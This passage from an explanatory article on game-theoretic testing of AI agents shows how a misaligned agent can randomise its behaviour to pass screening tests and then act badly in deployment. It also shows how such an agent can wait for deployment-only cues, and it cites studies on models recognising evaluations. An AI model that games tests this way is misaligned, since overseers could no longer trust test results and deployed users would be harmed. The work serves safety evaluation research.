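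In their model, the number of tests N is fixed, and the simplest policy is to deploy an agent only if it behaves well in all of them. A misaligned agent gets 0 if the tester does not deploy it, R if it behaves badly in deployment, and −1 if it behaves well there. Its expected payoff is gᴺ(R − (R + 1)g), which is highest at

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 4, the formula gives:

| Number of tests | Best g | Chance of passing them all |
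|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.4% |

More tests make the agent more careful, but g never exceeds 0.8, because above that level the agent would rather not be in deployment. Its chance of passing every test therefore falls towards zero as the number of tests grows.

This strong screening depends on the agent disliking good behaviour in deployment. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant gains 1 from each real task in which it writes insecure code and nothing from secure code. Its best rule is to write insecure code with probability 1/1,001 each time. It then passes all the tests about 37% of the time, and an assistant that passes writes about ten insecure programs in deployment.

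Kovařík and colleagues contrast this with a simple safety argument that assumes a misaligned assistant fails each test with a fixed probability of 1%. If half of all assistants are misaligned, passing 1,000 tests would reduce the odds that an assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. For the strategic assistant, passing the same tests reduces the probability only from 50% to 0.37/(0.37 + 1), or about 27%. Running 10,000 tests would hardly change this figure, because the assistant would lower its rate of insecure code to match, but it would then write only about one insecure program in deployment instead of ten.

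An agent that gains something from good behaviour in deployment can be easier to control. In the coding example, if secure code is worth more than 1/1,001 of what insecure code is worth to the assistant, its best rule is to write secure code every time. In the simulation problem, where the payoffs are 1 and 10, if the tester always runs N trials, the expected payoff is gᴺ(10 − 9g), and the best rule is to behave well every time when N is at least 9. The case N = 2 is the earlier example of an agent that meets one information set three times, whose best probability was 20/27.

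The tester can sometimes do better by deploying misaligned agents than by screening them all out. Suppose good behaviour in deployment is worth 1 to the tester and bad behaviour is worth −1. Deploying a misaligned agent then benefits the tester if the agent behaves well more than half the time, and an agent with R = 4 would accept behaving well up to 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that the tester can take advantage of this by running many tests and deploying any agent that behaves well in slightly less than 80% of them. A misaligned agent will behave well just often enough to exceed that threshold, so the tester deploys it almost every time and gains nearly 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from doing so.

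This policy works only if the tester commits to it in advance. If deploying a known misaligned agent benefited the tester, a tester free to decide afterwards would deploy every agent whatever the test results, and misaligned agents would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, the tester can't do better than deploying only the aligned agents. Testing forgetful agents still helps the tester get closer to that outcome. If the agents have perfect recall, tests without commitment don't help at all, even when the tester randomises how many to run, because, as with the step number, an agent that can count knows when no further test is possible.

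All these results assume that the tester recognises bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, the one that best serves the agent's own aims without any risk of detection. A misaligned agent never behaves well in that version, because the third action passes the tests as often as good behaviour does and serves its aims better. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their method to tasks that the tester can simulate and evaluate, and that matter to the agent only in deployment. For example, a tester can easily check a proof of a mathematical conjecture, but not a business plan that takes years to carry out.

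### Who does the planning

With an AI agent, different parties can do the planning and the acting. A developer who chooses the agent's policy, or a training process that shapes it, corresponds to the driver planning in the bar, and the agent at each call corresponds to the driver on the road. The best plan at g = 0.55 predicts the agent's behaviour only if training or the agent's own reasoning leads it to that plan.

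Suppose a company trains one policy for all calls on the total payoff of each run, and this payoff matches the agent's payoff in the simulation problem. After every run, a standard method makes each action in that run more likely, in proportion to the payoff. Averaged over many runs, these changes follow the slope of U(g), so training improves the policy as judged from the start of the run. With small steps, training reaches g = 0.55 from most starting points, but if the policy starts below g = 0.021, the slope is negative and training leads to g = 0, the worse equilibrium.

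A random starting point between 0 and 1 falls below 0.021 only about 2% of the time, but a model that already behaves badly in almost every trial would start there. The danger can grow with the number of trials. With nine certain trials, always behaving well is the best rule, but an agent that starts at g = 0.2 passes all nine only about once in two million runs. Until that happens, every run has a payoff of 0 and provides no training signal.

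How the training method credits the calls also matters. Suppose the software averages the changes over the calls in a run instead of adding them up, so that each call in a run with three calls receives only a third of the weight. Training then maximises the payoff divided by the number of calls, which in the simulation problem averages

(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.08g + 0.213g²).

The slope of this expression is negative for every g between 0 and 1, so training leads to bad behaviour wherever it starts. To follow the planning payoff, the method has to add up the changes from all the calls in a run.

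An agent that decides afresh at each call may depart from the best plan. If it assumes that its choice affects only the present call and that its other calls always behave badly, it will behave badly too. If it assumes that one choice settles every call, it will choose g = 0.55 with run-weighted beliefs and about 0.52 with visit-weighted beliefs. The latter choice is less than 0.01 worse than the best plan, so the choice between run-weighted and visit-weighted beliefs matters less here than what the agent believes about its other calls.

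Chen and colleagues avoid these complications by assuming that the agent's choice at each call agrees with the best plan. They argue that strategically capable agents would avoid being inconsistent over time. They also suggest that developers may be able to influence how an agent evaluates its choices, and might even choose a combination that makes it inconsistent.

### Whether AI systems recognise tests

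Chen and colleagues show that screening can work even when tests and deployment differ. Given enough tests, it works if every cue the agent might see in deployment has at least some minimum probability of appearing in each test. Whichever cue prompts the agent to behave badly will then appear in many of the tests.

A cue that appears only in deployment can defeat the tests completely. In the simulation problem, let a share q of deployments contain such a cue. The agent behaves badly whenever it sees the cue, and behaves well with probability g otherwise. Its expected payoff is

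(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9(1 − q)g).

Once q is above about 0.34, the best choice is g = 1. An agent with q = 0.35 passes every trial, however many are run, so the tester always deploys it. It then behaves badly in 35% of runs, compared with 22% when there is no cue. Kovařík and colleagues describe this strategy as waiting for a green flag. They point out that cues which appear only in tests have a different effect, because an agent that sees no cue has more reason to think it is in deployment and may risk behaving badly.

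Recent studies suggest that language models often pick up such cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts from evaluations and from real use. In all six, a simple classifier given the activity for one random prompt of each kind could tell which was which more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it when deciding what to do.

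*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures recognition more directly, by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment. The benchmark has 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts, covering both conversations and longer coding tasks. A direct question may prompt a model to notice something it would have overlooked during the task, so success on this benchmark doesn't prove that the model would behave differently in a test.

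*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Other findings it cites are that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test, and that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

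A modeller should therefore not assume that trials and deployment share one information set just because the tester tried to make them look alike. If the agent can recognise tests, the assumption is doubtful even if its current behaviour hardly changes, because the calculations above concern an agent that uses every cue it has. The assumption may still predict behaviour reasonably well for a system that recognises tests but doesn't act on that recognition. Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from such simple models directly to real systems, such as the conclusion that enough tests can make the harm arbitrarily small.

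### Forgetting for the sake of privacy

Sometimes an agent is meant to forget. Tewolde and colleagues repeat an example from Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld of an assistant that takes over a car when the human driver makes a serious mistake, but is not allowed to store information about the driver. Each time it takes over, it has to judge how good the driver is without knowing how often it has taken over before.

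The visit-weighted beliefs from the absent-minded driver problem apply here. Suppose half of all drivers are careful and need one takeover a year, and half are careless and need nine. Nine out of ten takeovers then involve a careless driver. An assistant deciding how long to keep control on this occasion should therefore assign a 90% probability, rather than 50%, to the driver being careless.

Forgetting may also help inventors, who often have to reveal an idea to an investor before they can sell it and risk having the investor take it. Tewolde and colleagues mention a proposal to let an AI agent assess the idea and then forget it. If the agent randomises, however, an inventor can exploit its absentmindedness by resubmitting the same idea. An idea that the agent accepts with probability 10% each time has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of being accepted at least once in ten submissions.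 A deterministic rule would prevent this, as would counting each inventor's submissions without recording their contents.

The inventor also has to trust that the agent forgets. Schlegel and Sun propose running such agents in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data even from the computer's owner. Outsiders can verify which program is running there, and so check that it follows the agreed rules for deleting what it has seen.
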